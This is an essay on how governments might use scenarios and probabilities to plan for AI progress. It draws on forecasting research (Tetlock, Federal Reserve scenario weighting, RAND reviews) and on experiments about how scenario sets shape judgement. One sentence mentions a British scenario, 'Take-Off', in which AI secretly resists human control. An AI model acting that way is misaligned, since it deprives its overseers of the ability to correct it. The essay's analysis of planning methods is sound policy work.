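*AI 2027* says in a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, that its authors "emphatically" do not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the story does not come true. There is little reason to doubt their intentions, but the story could still have effects they don't intend. Kokotajlo gave Huang a fuller answer. By her account, he did not expect the story to influence events that much, and thought policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to fix things quietly.

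The first of these arguments looks weaker now that a vice president has read the story and its reception has surprised its authors. The others are stronger. People who think the default path is dangerous can hardly warn anyone about it without describing it, and Harms argues that governments will abandon a race only if they share an understanding of why racing is a bad idea. Huang asked why the authors didn't wait and publish their recommendations together with the story. Plan A came out 15 months after AI 2027. Until then, readers had a detailed account of how the race goes, and the only alternative they had was an escape that depended on luck.

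Huang's interviewer suggested marking the turning points in the story and naming the action that would have changed each one, a remedy that would have taken much less than 15 months. AI 2027 contains at least one turning point where a mid-sized country could act. In the scenario, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only releases outside the company as deployment, so British officials learn nothing about the systems it uses internally. A government negotiating a similar agreement could ask for internal use to count as deployment.

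## The case for attaching probabilities

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published forecasts alongside AI 2027, though many readers missed them. The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations chose not to give likelihoods for their scenarios. Forecasters think ministers need likelihoods to judge how much money and attention each scenario deserves.

### What a list of futures leaves out

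Suppose the mid-sized country's ministers return to their choice of AI agency. An option's expected score is the sum of its scores in each future, each multiplied by the probability of that future. The large agency scored 8 out of 10 if AI progress abroad was fast and 3 if it was slow. With a 90% chance of fast progress, its expected score is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5.

| Chance of fast progress | Large agency | Existing regulators | Small agency |
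|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 1.6 | 6 |

Each option is best in one row. Founding the small agency carries the smallest regret, but ministers who are nearly sure that progress will be fast should still found the large one. They can't tell which row they are in from two scenarios called "fast" and "slow".

Probabilities also let readers score advisers' forecasts and see whose judgement to trust, which they can't do if an adviser only writes a scenario in which hospitals "could" lose access to American models. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser who gives a 30% chance that hospitals will lose access by 2030 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if they do and 0.3² = 0.09 if they don't. Lower is better, and anyone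 can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Luck mostly evens out across a hundred questions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock used this kind of scoring in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), he and Peter Scoblic report that his best volunteers scored 30% better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information.

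They also worry that a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. A British official will probably remember "Take-Off", in which AI secretly resists human control, better than "Slow Burn", and has no probabilities to correct any impression that it is more likely.

### The unpacking effect

Adding steps to a story can make it feel more likely, as in the conjunction problem. A different error, called the unpacking effect, can occur when people split an outcome into several detailed versions. The probabilities they give the versions often add up to more than the probability they gave the whole outcome.

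For example, an adviser might give a 20% chance that the hospitals lose access to American models by 2032. A colleague then asks how likely each possible cause is. The adviser gives 12% to an export ban, 9% to a dispute over prices, 8% to the supplier's bankruptcy and 7% to a chip shortage. If only one of these can be the cause, the chances add up to 36%, even though the adviser has learned nothing new.

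The higher figure may be the better one, since the adviser may have forgotten at first that companies go bankrupt. But imagining ways for access to continue would also raise the adviser's estimate that it will. If that estimate reaches 90%, the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 126%.

Tetlock looked for this effect among political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts gave probabilities for possible futures of Canada, including its breakup, and of the Japanese economy. They then worked through detailed scenarios, an exercise consultants recommend as a cure for overconfidence, and judged the probabilities again. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% afterwards.

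According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger for experts than for non-specialists, and for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. Adding detail to a scenario also made the effect worse. It was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions, although they were the better forecasters in the rest of the study. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, were protected from the effect because they dismissed stories that didn't fit their theory.

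Dividing every probability by the total makes the sum 100% again but doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and 25% that it breaks up. After imagining four routes to a break-up, the expert gives 22% to each and 70% to staying together, a total of 158%. Dividing by 1.58 leaves a 44% chance of staying together and 56% of breaking up. (The individual figures are invented.) When Tetlock's foxes learned of their error, they made a similar adjustment, moving towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise, while the hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates.

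It is less clear that the exercises made forecasts worse. Caplan reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, but LeCompte describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited. Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so a high estimate of a Canadian break-up was not obviously foolish. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and the later tournament tested scenario training on a much wider range of events.

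Probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake regardless of what happened to Canada, though, and people who write AI scenarios could encourage the same mistake. A set with four detailed disasters and one success may make readers more pessimistic than a set with one of each, even if the writers only wanted to cover more kinds of disaster.

### Why many planners refuse to give probabilities

Scenario planners reply that a probability is of little use if nobody has good grounds for it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but forecasters of human-level AI have no past cases to use. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time companies would need to put such machines to work may not explain the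 69-year gap. The wording of a question could also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stayed the same.

Forecasting also gets harder the further ahead people look. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that people do little better than chance on questions about events five years away. A good record on other subjects doesn't guarantee good forecasts of AI. Sarma and colleagues describe a comparison of forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress by more than machine learning researchers did, and did so again in the second year.

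Some critics accept rough probabilities but consider exact ones spurious. A textbook for intelligence analysts questions whether anything but the analyst's conviction separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. The forecasts became less accurate when the researchers rounded them to the few levels that phrases like "likely" can express. So the small differences carried information, at least for the relatively short-term questions in such tournaments.

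Planners also fear that people who are given probabilities will go back to relying on a single forecast. Shell's managers adopted the middle scenario as their best guess even without probabilities. Ministers who read that four futures have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% might plan only for the first, although it has a 60% chance of not happening. The 10% future might be the one in which hospitals lose their best tools and can't replace them. Scoblic and Tetlock agree that an event's probability is a poor guide to its importance.

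These are good reasons to give ministers a range along with the stakes, but they don't remove probability from the decision. A government that signs a ten-year contract without a backup is betting that access will probably continue, whether or not anyone has written down the odds. If its advisers write them down, colleagues can challenge them. A wide range may also be enough to choose between options. For example, the small agency has the highest expected score at any chance of fast progress between 20% and 50%.

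The probability of a scenario is harder to interpret. The five British scenarios cover so few of the possible combinations that 2030 is very unlikely to match any of them exactly. Giving the five a total probability of 100% would mean that nothing else could happen. Planners can avoid this problem by forecasting smaller events or reserving some probability for futures nobody has described.

### Forecasting the early signs

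Scoblic and Tetlock propose forecasting the early signs of a scenario instead of the scenario itself. Planners write their scenarios as usual, then add to each a cluster of questions about events people can observe fairly soon. Forecasters estimate the answers and keep updating them. Each question must be so precise that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will hospitals come to depend on AI?" would fail this test.

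Their example is a RAND set of four scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". The set covers rise, fall and everything in between, so an American official would struggle to act on it. Two signs of a triumphant China would be that at the end of 2020 it controlled Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, and that in 2023 its economy grew by more than 10%. Neither happened, but growth that fast was always unlikely, so its absence did little to distinguish among the other three scenarios.

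A question is more useful if its answer would probably differ between scenarios. Suppose the hospital advisers give a 20% chance that access to American models ends by 2032. They ask forecasters whether the American government will require licences for foreign hospitals by the end of 2028. The advisers put the chance of a licence rule at 60% if access is going to end and 10% if it isn't.

| | Access ends | Access continues | Total |
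|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence rule by 2028** | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 20% |
| **No licence rule** | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 80% |

If the licence rule appears, the chance of losing access rises to 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 8 ÷ 80 = 10%. The ministers can also update their estimate before they know whether the rule will appear. If forecasters raise the chance of the rule from 20% to 50%, the chance of losing access rises to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

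Older warning systems lack this advantage. In the early 1960s American intelligence officials listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might come before a Soviet bloc attack. Such a list gives no warning until something on it happens, and analysts who have imagined an attack tend to see signs of one. Scoblic and Tetlock think precise questions reduce this bias, especially questions whose answers could count against a scenario.

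*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied a similar idea to the world of 2025. It collected crowd forecasts of trends such as US–China relations and public interest in automation, and linked them to policy-relevant scenarios.

The 60% and the 10% are the weakest numbers in the hospital example. Anyone can check in 2029 whether the licence rule appeared, but how strongly it predicts a loss of access can't be checked until 2032, and even then there will be only one case.

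### Weighting scenarios at the Federal Reserve

Economists have decades of data, which allows a more formal approach. Staff at the US Federal Reserve brief its interest-rate committee with a main forecast, the baseline, and several alternative scenarios. The alternatives usually come with a single figure for growth and no probability. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, propose a way to weight them:

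1. **Turn each scenario into a range of outcomes.** They start with the baseline's range and change it as little as possible, so that its midpoint matches the scenario's growth figure.
2. **Add a "backstop".** This is an artificial scenario with a very wide range, to allow for futures that the staff left out.
3. **Choose a reference forecast.** They use a separate statistical forecast that gives a probability for every level of growth.
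4. **Find the best weights.** They combine the scenarios in whatever proportions come closest to the reference.

To measure closeness, they imagine that someone draws a growth figure at random from either the reference or the combination, then guesses which it came from in proportion to the odds. If p is the reference's density and f is the combination's, the guess is wrong with probability ∫ f(y)p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy. This reaches 50% only if the two are identical.

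They tried the method on the scenarios that the staff wrote in December 2007, the month in which the American recession began.

| Scenario for 2008 | Growth | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 0.27 |
| Better export performance | 1.9% | 0.27 |
| Backstop | 1.4% | 0.27 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 0.08 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 0.04 |
| Market-based interest rate | 1.6% | 0.03 |
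| Greater housing correction | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 0.02 |

The three largest weights are equal because the researchers did not let any scenario outweigh the baseline. The large weight on the backstop is a sign that the set was too narrow. The reference gave a 10% chance that the economy would shrink by 1.7% or more, but in the worst scenario it shrank by only 0.4%. Adrian and colleagues put the set's incompleteness at 28–29%, compared with about 9% for the December 2018 set. The economy actually shrank by more than 2% during 2008.

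Nobody could have achieved this apparent success at the time, because the method's reference came from a series that the New York Fed began publishing in 2023 and extended back to 1989. The weights also depend on which reference the researchers choose. For 2018, the baseline's weight rose from 0.64 to 0.89 when they used the Federal Reserve Board's own reference instead.

The weights are also not probabilities that the stories will come true. "Greater housing correction" got a weight of only 0.02 because its growth figure was close to the baseline's, so it added little to the combination. A committee member who read the table as a list of risks would have worried least about housing just as the housing market was weakening the economy.

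### What RAND recommends for AI

No comparable reference forecast exists for AI, but ministers could easily use the same backstop. They could divide 80% of the probability among the five British scenarios, treating each as a group of similar futures, and keep 20% for "none of these". The figures would still be guesses, but a plan that worked only if one of the five scenarios occurred would look risky.

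Sarma and colleagues give probabilities a smaller role. Their RAND review covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They recommend using these forecasts to structure scenarios rather than planning around one predicted date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for early AGI in the same way, and they warn against planning only for "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". This approach helps governments decide which scenarios to plan for, but is less useful for deciding how much to spend on each.

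The review also recommends conditional questions, because ministers can know that an event has a 20% chance without knowing whether they can change that chance. The hospital advisers could ask how likely the country is to lose access if it joins an American-led safety agreement, and how likely if it stays out. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree on the answers. But ministers should be careful not to assume that joining explains the difference between the two figures. Countries that join might keep their access because they were already close allies.

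Its third recommendation is to agree in advance on triggers, which are observable events that start a review or a prepared action. For example, planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. Different policies need different triggers. Security measures should take effect as soon as a system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before its release. Retraining schemes can start once there are signs of job losses, but governments have to prepare the laws and budgets years earlier.

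Sarma and colleagues oppose "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years without any single milestone changing policy much. They conclude that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that people will argue about what each one means. The same history could support firmer commitments, since governments found it easy to ignore milestones that did not require them to act. The ministers could use both approaches. They could release money for backup computers as soon as the American government announces a licence rule, and hold a review when AI passes a threshold whose meaning is less clear.

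## Does the structure of a set improve judgement?

Most arguments for one structure over another depend on guesses about how readers will react. People who favour pairs expect two opposite futures to stop a minister from trusting a single forecast, while those who favour larger sets expect ministers to keep their options open after seeing how many ways events could go. Psychologists and management researchers have tested some of these guesses by giving scenarios to only some people, or by questioning the same people before and after a workshop. They have mostly measured forecasts and confidence, and only occasionally whether people notice possibilities they had missed.

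### Best-case and worst-case pairs

The most discouraging result for pairs comes from a test of sales forecasting in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). The researchers asked 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey to forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets, using graphs of the past 20 weeks. They had made up the figures by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the ideal forecast was always 125.

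One group saw only the graphs. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read more strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and a favourable economy, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. The students then decided how many units of each product to make in a factory that could produce 750 in total.

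| | No scenarios | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average error of forecasts (units) | 16.88 | 24.27 | 23.37 |
| Expected sales from production plans (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

The students who read scenarios made forecasting errors about 40% larger than those of the students who saw only the graphs, and they also made worse production plans. A commercial forecasting program, using the same graphs, had an average error of 10.67. The researchers recalculated the plans, replacing the students' forecasts with the program's and adjusting every plan to use the factory's full capacity. The groups' plans no longer differed significantly. All three groups had been about equally likely to leave capacity unused, so the students with scenarios probably made worse plans because their forecasts were less accurate.

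The pairs didn't reduce overconfidence either. The students said how sure they were that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast. Even someone who correctly forecast 125 should have answered only 38% for the steadier products and 20% for the more erratic ones. In all but six of 408 answers, the students' confidence implied that demand varied less than it did. The three groups were about equally overconfident.

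Goodwin and colleagues think each student used the scenario that fitted the latest figure and ignored the other. If demand has just fallen, for example, a supplier dispute seems to explain the fall, and the good reviews seem irrelevant. People tend to read too much into the last point on a graph even without scenarios. In the researchers' statistical model, when last week's demand for a steady product was 10 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units and students with scenarios by about 15. The researchers based their explanation on the pattern of errors and did not ask the students which scenario they had used.

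Shell's planners switched to presenting scenarios in pairs because managers given three adopted the middle one as their forecast. If Goodwin and colleagues are right, people given two may adopt whichever one fits the latest news.

The test put scenarios at a disadvantage, though, because the events in the stories had no effect on demand, so paying attention to them could only make a student's forecasts worse. In a real company, a supplier dispute might well cut sales, and a manager who knew about it would forecast better. People also don't normally use scenario planning to look one week ahead. The experiment is good evidence that a balanced pair can distort a forecast, but it can't show whether useful information in the scenarios would have outweighed the distortion.

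*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two further experiments, in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a particular scenario came true. Some had seen only that scenario, while others had also seen its opposite. People who had seen both gave more extreme forecasts for the original scenario and were more confident in them, even though the opposite scenario describes a different future and should not have affected their forecasts.

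This could affect the table of scores that the mid-sized country's advisers drew up for their AI agency. In an invented example, an adviser who reads only about fast AI progress expects unemployment to reach 9%. After also reading about slow progress, the same adviser might put it at 11% in the fast future. The fast future is the same, but it now seems further from the slow one, so preparing for the wrong one looks like a worse mistake.

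### Plans that people hope will succeed

Unlike the Bilkent students, who had no stake in the sales of an imaginary phone, people often have a stake in the futures they plan for, particularly if they start from one they want. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), by Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, describes five experiments on how people predict when they will finish their own work.

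In the first, students at a Canadian university chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, realistic or worst-case scenario for completing it. They worked out when they would finish if the scenario came true, then predicted when they would actually finish. The researchers telephoned them after the deadline to find out what had happened.

| Scenario written | Finish if it came true | Real prediction | Actual finish |
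|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days early | 1.5 days early | 0.5 days late |
| Realistic | 1.4 days early | 1.1 days early | 0.3 days early |
| Worst case | 0.7 days late | 1.4 days early | 0.1 days early |

The students who had just described a worst-case scenario were no more cautious than the others. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did. Their "realistic" scenarios also resembled best-case ones and contained an average of 0.5 obstacles, compared with 5.9 in the worst-case scenarios.

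Writing more than one scenario didn't improve students' judgement. In the second experiment, each student wrote three different scenarios, and only the first, usually the most hopeful, predicted the student's final answer. In the third, students wrote a best case and a worst case in either order, and their predictions were no more accurate than those of students who wrote nothing. The students who wrote scenarios would have been more accurate if they had relied on their worst cases, which were closer to what happened than their best cases.

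The students might have ignored their pessimistic scenarios because they found them far-fetched, so the researchers asked 98 others to write scenarios about finishing their tax returns and told some of them to make the scenarios plausible. A plausible optimistic scenario led to earlier predictions than an implausible one, but a plausible pessimistic scenario had no more effect than an implausible one. The researchers then showed these scenarios to another 98 students and asked when the writers would finish. These students predicted 22 days before the deadline when the scenario was optimistic and 6 days before it when the scenario was pessimistic. They took the pessimistic scenarios into account but overreacted to both kinds, since the writers finished about 12 days early on average.

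Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people disregard bad scenarios about their own projects because they want to succeed and believe they can overcome the obstacles. But the outsiders also knew less about the writers' circumstances, and they read the stories instead of writing them. The researchers caution that their students worked alone on tasks with deadlines, whereas a company such as Shell examines its scenarios in a formal process.

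These experiments give reason to worry about one part of backcasting, though they are not a test of it, since no one in them reasoned backwards from a goal. The backcast for the country's hospitals assumed that hiring and training would go ahead without interruption, which makes it a best-case scenario with dates. The officials who wrote it might keep to those dates even after a colleague described how the programme could fail.

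A story about a plan can also affect people who did not write it. *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021) reviews a 2002 study in which Lisa Sedor gave business experts and MBA students scenarios about a company's plans to increase its earnings. The readers forecast higher earnings, especially if the company had recently lost money. A reader who follows Plan A's main story from one success to the next may come to expect success for a similar reason, even though Plan A is much more careful than a company's account of its own prospects and its authors put low odds on it.

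### One scenario, then several

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) tested scenarios on people who make infrastructure decisions, rather than on students predicting their own homework. They ran workshops for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. Executives, officials and other specialists judged which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years, and the agencies said they would use the advice.

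The team had built four scenarios by crossing uncertainties. Each workshop used three or four of them and followed the same steps:

1. Each expert recommended for or against the investments and stated a level of confidence.
2. The experts split into groups, and each group studied a single scenario.
3. Each group voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in its scenario.
4. The experts answered the first questionnaire again.
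5. Everyone watched videos of all the scenarios and heard the other groups' verdicts.
6. The experts answered the questionnaire a final time.

After the fourth step, the port's experts had changed either their recommendation or their confidence in it for 288 of their 404 judgements. They tended to move towards whatever suited the scenario they had studied. Of the changed judgements about investments that the group considered useful, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Of those about investments that the group considered wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

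Someone who has read only AI 2027 is in the same position as an expert halfway through the workshop. Such a minister would probably be more inclined to support measures that suit a fast race between two powers, such as protecting AI models from theft, and less inclined to support ones that are useful if progress is slow. Crawford also describes an experiment in which people found a single scenario more believable than several divergent ones, which could strengthen the effect.

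However, the experts who changed their minds had also voted on the investments. Some may have been responding more to a persuasive colleague than to the scenario. A person reading AI 2027 alone would not face that kind of pressure, though they might well read it because colleagues were talking about it.

Seeing all the scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident on average. At the port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, on a scale from 0.5 (a toss-up) to 1 (certain), even though nearly 70% of the individual judgements had changed. It is hard to say whether lower confidence would have been an improvement, because nobody can tell how overconfident the experts were until we know whether their 30-year recommendations were right.

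The federal agency's workshop produced a clearer change. Twenty-seven experts chose among four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a type of infrastructure. The experts chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%.

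This supports the claim that considering several scenarios encourages people to keep their options open, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, there was no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. The experts may therefore have changed their minds after a day of listening to other specialists, or because the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was. Second, the statistical test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so one person becoming more cautious could change up to 13 of them.

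Preferring flexibility isn't always good judgement. If ministers have good reason to be nearly sure that AI progress will be fast, they should found the large agency rather than the small, flexible one.

### Scenarios instead of probabilities

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues studied a similar trade-off with a comparison group. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a wide range of strategies. One version of the tool presented best-estimate probabilities and the other presented alternative scenarios, according to the project page of the same title from the Center for Climate Systems Research.

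Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often than people who saw forecasts. Robust strategies did well across the full range of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the scenario group's attention to the worst futures.

Newby-Clark's students ignored their worst cases, while Gong's participants took more notice of them. One likely reason is that the fishery was not a personal project, so the participants had nothing to gain by believing it would thrive, much like the students who read about other people's tax returns. Another is that Gong's participants had to choose a strategy instead of predicting a date, and a worst case matters to a choice even if it is unlikely.

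This is the most direct evidence on whether decision-makers should see likelihoods. The Government Office for Science left them out, and could therefore expect its readers to choose more robust policies. But if forecasters have useful information about the odds, ministers who see only scenarios may spend too much on protection against unlikely disasters. The comparison also didn't test showing people scenarios together with forecasts of their early signs, as Scoblic and Tetlock recommend.

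The form of the scenarios may also matter. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran experiments on scenarios selected by a computer in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*.

### Why the results on confidence conflict

Consultants often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence. Two studies from the 1990s disagreed about whether this works. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker asked MBA students to give estimates, each with a range, about issues they cared about, such as a company's profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, suggesting that they had become less confident.

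In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people either no scenario, one or two, and asked them to forecast topics such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over the next 50 years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

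Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish between how sure people feel about a forecast and how wide a range of values they consider possible. For example, an adviser who reads two scenarios might widen a forecast of unemployment from 6–8% to 5–12%, yet feel surer of it after giving it more thought. Crawford reports that people who read one scenario gave narrower ranges, while those who read a high and a low one gave wider ranges. Reading the pair therefore led people to consider more outcomes, as supporters of paired scenarios would hope, but did not make them feel less certain.

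Schoemaker's results for pairs of scenarios suggest the opposite. According to Crawford, students who worked with one scenario gave wider ranges, but those who wrote a high and a low scenario gave narrower ones. Schoemaker thought this was because the extreme scenarios were hard to believe. A student who can't write a convincing story in which profits triple may decide that profits are unlikely to rise much.

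Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that participants had written their own scenarios in the studies that lowered confidence, but had read someone else's in the studies that raised it. They suggest that people find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant. If so, ministers would have a reason to help write a set instead of commissioning one. But Crawford's account of Schoemaker's study counts against this, since students who read a ready-made scenario widened their ranges even more than those who wrote one.

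The two studies also differed in many other ways. Schoemaker's students spent a week on questions from their own work or home lives and looked one to five years ahead. Kuhn and Sniezek's participants spent less than 45 minutes on general social issues and looked 10 to 50 years ahead. Phadnis and colleagues add that Schoemaker had no control group. The students' ranges might have widened simply because they had thought about the same question twice.

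Schoemaker suggested that scenarios might work by using one mistake to counteract another. People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a simple event, so a vivid story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely than it should, which helps someone who had been ignoring unusual outcomes altogether. The unpacking effect involves the same kind of inflation, but Schoemaker treats it as a benefit.

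Schoemaker's theory has not held up well. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that Phadnis and colleagues did not find the effect it predicts and that their own similar experiment failed to reproduce Schoemaker's findings. They add that a different result in a different setting doesn't prove the original wrong, because groups, problems and methods vary so much. But these failures make the theory a poor basis for telling ministers that scenarios will make them less overconfident.

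Larger sets have not clearly done better than pairs. In a 1987 experiment by Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol, people made forecasts from past data, some using an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario as well. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios made people more confident but no more accurate. Crawford reports that people who used them were also just as surprised as the others to learn how wrong they had been, even though preparing people for surprise is one of the main things scenario planners promise.

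### Taking part and feeling helped

In most of these experiments, people read a few paragraphs or wrote a page by themselves. A company that uses scenario planning does much more, and the benefits might come from the whole process. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested this with 252 graduate management students. They looked for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain rather than a loss. For example, a minister might approve an AI system that "keeps 90% of jobs" but reject the same system if told it "destroys 10% of jobs".

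Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decisions more than traditional strategic planning tools did. According to Crawford, students who went through the full process benefited more than those who went through part of it, and the partial process may have been no better than none. This is the most encouraging of the controlled experiments. If the result holds for ministers, sending them a finished booklet of scenarios may do little for their judgement, however well the set is structured.

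The improvement in decisions is less certain than the reduction in bias, because the students rated the quality of their own decisions. Much of the other evidence has the same weakness. Crawford reviewed 16 publications on scenario planning and biased thinking, including six by Thomas Chermack and colleagues that compared participants' questionnaire answers before and after a workshop. In those studies, people often said they communicated better or thought more about their organisation as a system.

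Goodwin's students show why such answers need checking. Those who had read scenarios rated them above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for usefulness in forecasting, but made worse forecasts than the students who had none.

Few researchers have checked whether scenarios help people notice what they had missed. Crawford describes a study in which Ron Bradfield watched four groups of students build scenarios over a day. The students based their scenarios largely on recent news, and resisted when the organisers encouraged them to consider more extreme outcomes. Officials who used two uncertainties about AI to build a grid of scenarios might likewise choose two from that month's headlines. The grid would still give them four futures, but all four would be variations on what they were already thinking about.

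The material people read before a workshop can also influence them. In her own experiments, Crawford varied whether a description of an organisation made its situation sound threatening. Even small changes in the information affected how people generated and evaluated ideas at several stages of the process. If this is right, two teams using the same structure could produce quite different scenarios because one read a more alarming briefing.

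### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments gave similar groups the same facts in different structures, which would be necessary to find out which structure improves judgement most. Kuhn and Sniezek compared one scenario with two. Newby-Clark and colleagues tested pairs and sets of three, but in separate experiments. Crawford describes no study that compares a pair with a larger set, or compares either with a future that people want. Crawford's literature search ended in May 2018, so later studies could have made these comparisons, but Derbyshire and colleagues called experiments on scenario planning "extremely rare" in 2023.

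A government could run such a test on its own staff. Suppose it randomly divides 250 officials into five groups of 50. Four groups receive the same facts about AI as a pair, a grid, a wanted future with a backcast, or a dated story, and the fifth receives a plain list. Each official then does three things:

- writes down every event that could ruin a plan to run the country's hospitals on American models;
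- gives a range for 20 figures that anyone can look up a year later, such as the price of the best model, and aims to be right 80% of the time;
- chooses among several contracts for the hospitals.

Each group would produce 1,000 ranges, and about 800 of those ranges would contain the right answer if the group's members were neither overconfident nor underconfident. The researchers would also have to compare how wide the ranges are, because an official can always be right by giving a wide enough range. Comparing the lists would show whether a grid helps people think of more possibilities than a story does. The fifth group matters because Goodwin's students did best with no scenarios.

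Until someone runs a test like this, ministers have to judge which existing results apply to AI. Derbyshire and colleagues warn that students solving artificial problems may not behave like executives or officials, which is a good reason to be careful with the exact numbers from Bilkent. The Bilkent problem also differed from AI in that the latest movement in demand was pure noise, whereas a much better AI model may be real evidence that progress is speeding up. Officials who change their minds after such a release are not necessarily making the students' mistake. They are more likely to be making it if they switch to the "fast" scenario after every impressive release and back to the "slow" one after every disappointment.

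The experiments on personal projects suggest that ministers will react differently to different parts of the same scenario. They control the programme that trains hospital staff, so they may dismiss a story in which it runs a year late. They may give too much weight to a story about losing access because of American export policy, which they don't control. It would make sense to ask another department to estimate when the training programme will finish. The outsiders in the tax experiment were not especially accurate, but they did at least respond to bad news.

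The freight workshops are the closest match to AI strategy, since real specialists were advising on expensive projects that would last for decades. At the port, experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it only 37% of the time after studying a scenario, compared with 71% for all judgements. Many people who advise governments on AI are already certain, either that superintelligence is a few years away or that it is a fantasy, so they are probably the least likely to change their minds after studying a single scenario, whichever future it describes.

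## Do scenario sets include the future that arrives?

An experiment can show how a set of scenarios affects its readers. Checking whether the set included the real future takes much longer, because researchers have to wait to see what happens. They have checked British energy scenarios and American intelligence reports on the future of world politics, and enough time has passed to start checking the AI scenarios written since 2023.

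### Three checks

Suppose the hospital advisers write a set of scenarios in 2027 and their successors take it out again in 2032. The successors could check three things:

- **Range.** Did the figures that mattered, such as the price of the best model, fall between the lowest and highest values in the set?
- **Deciding factor.** Did the set vary whatever turned out to settle the matter? If the hospitals lost their AI because the supplier went bankrupt, a grid based on export rules and open-weight models fails this check.
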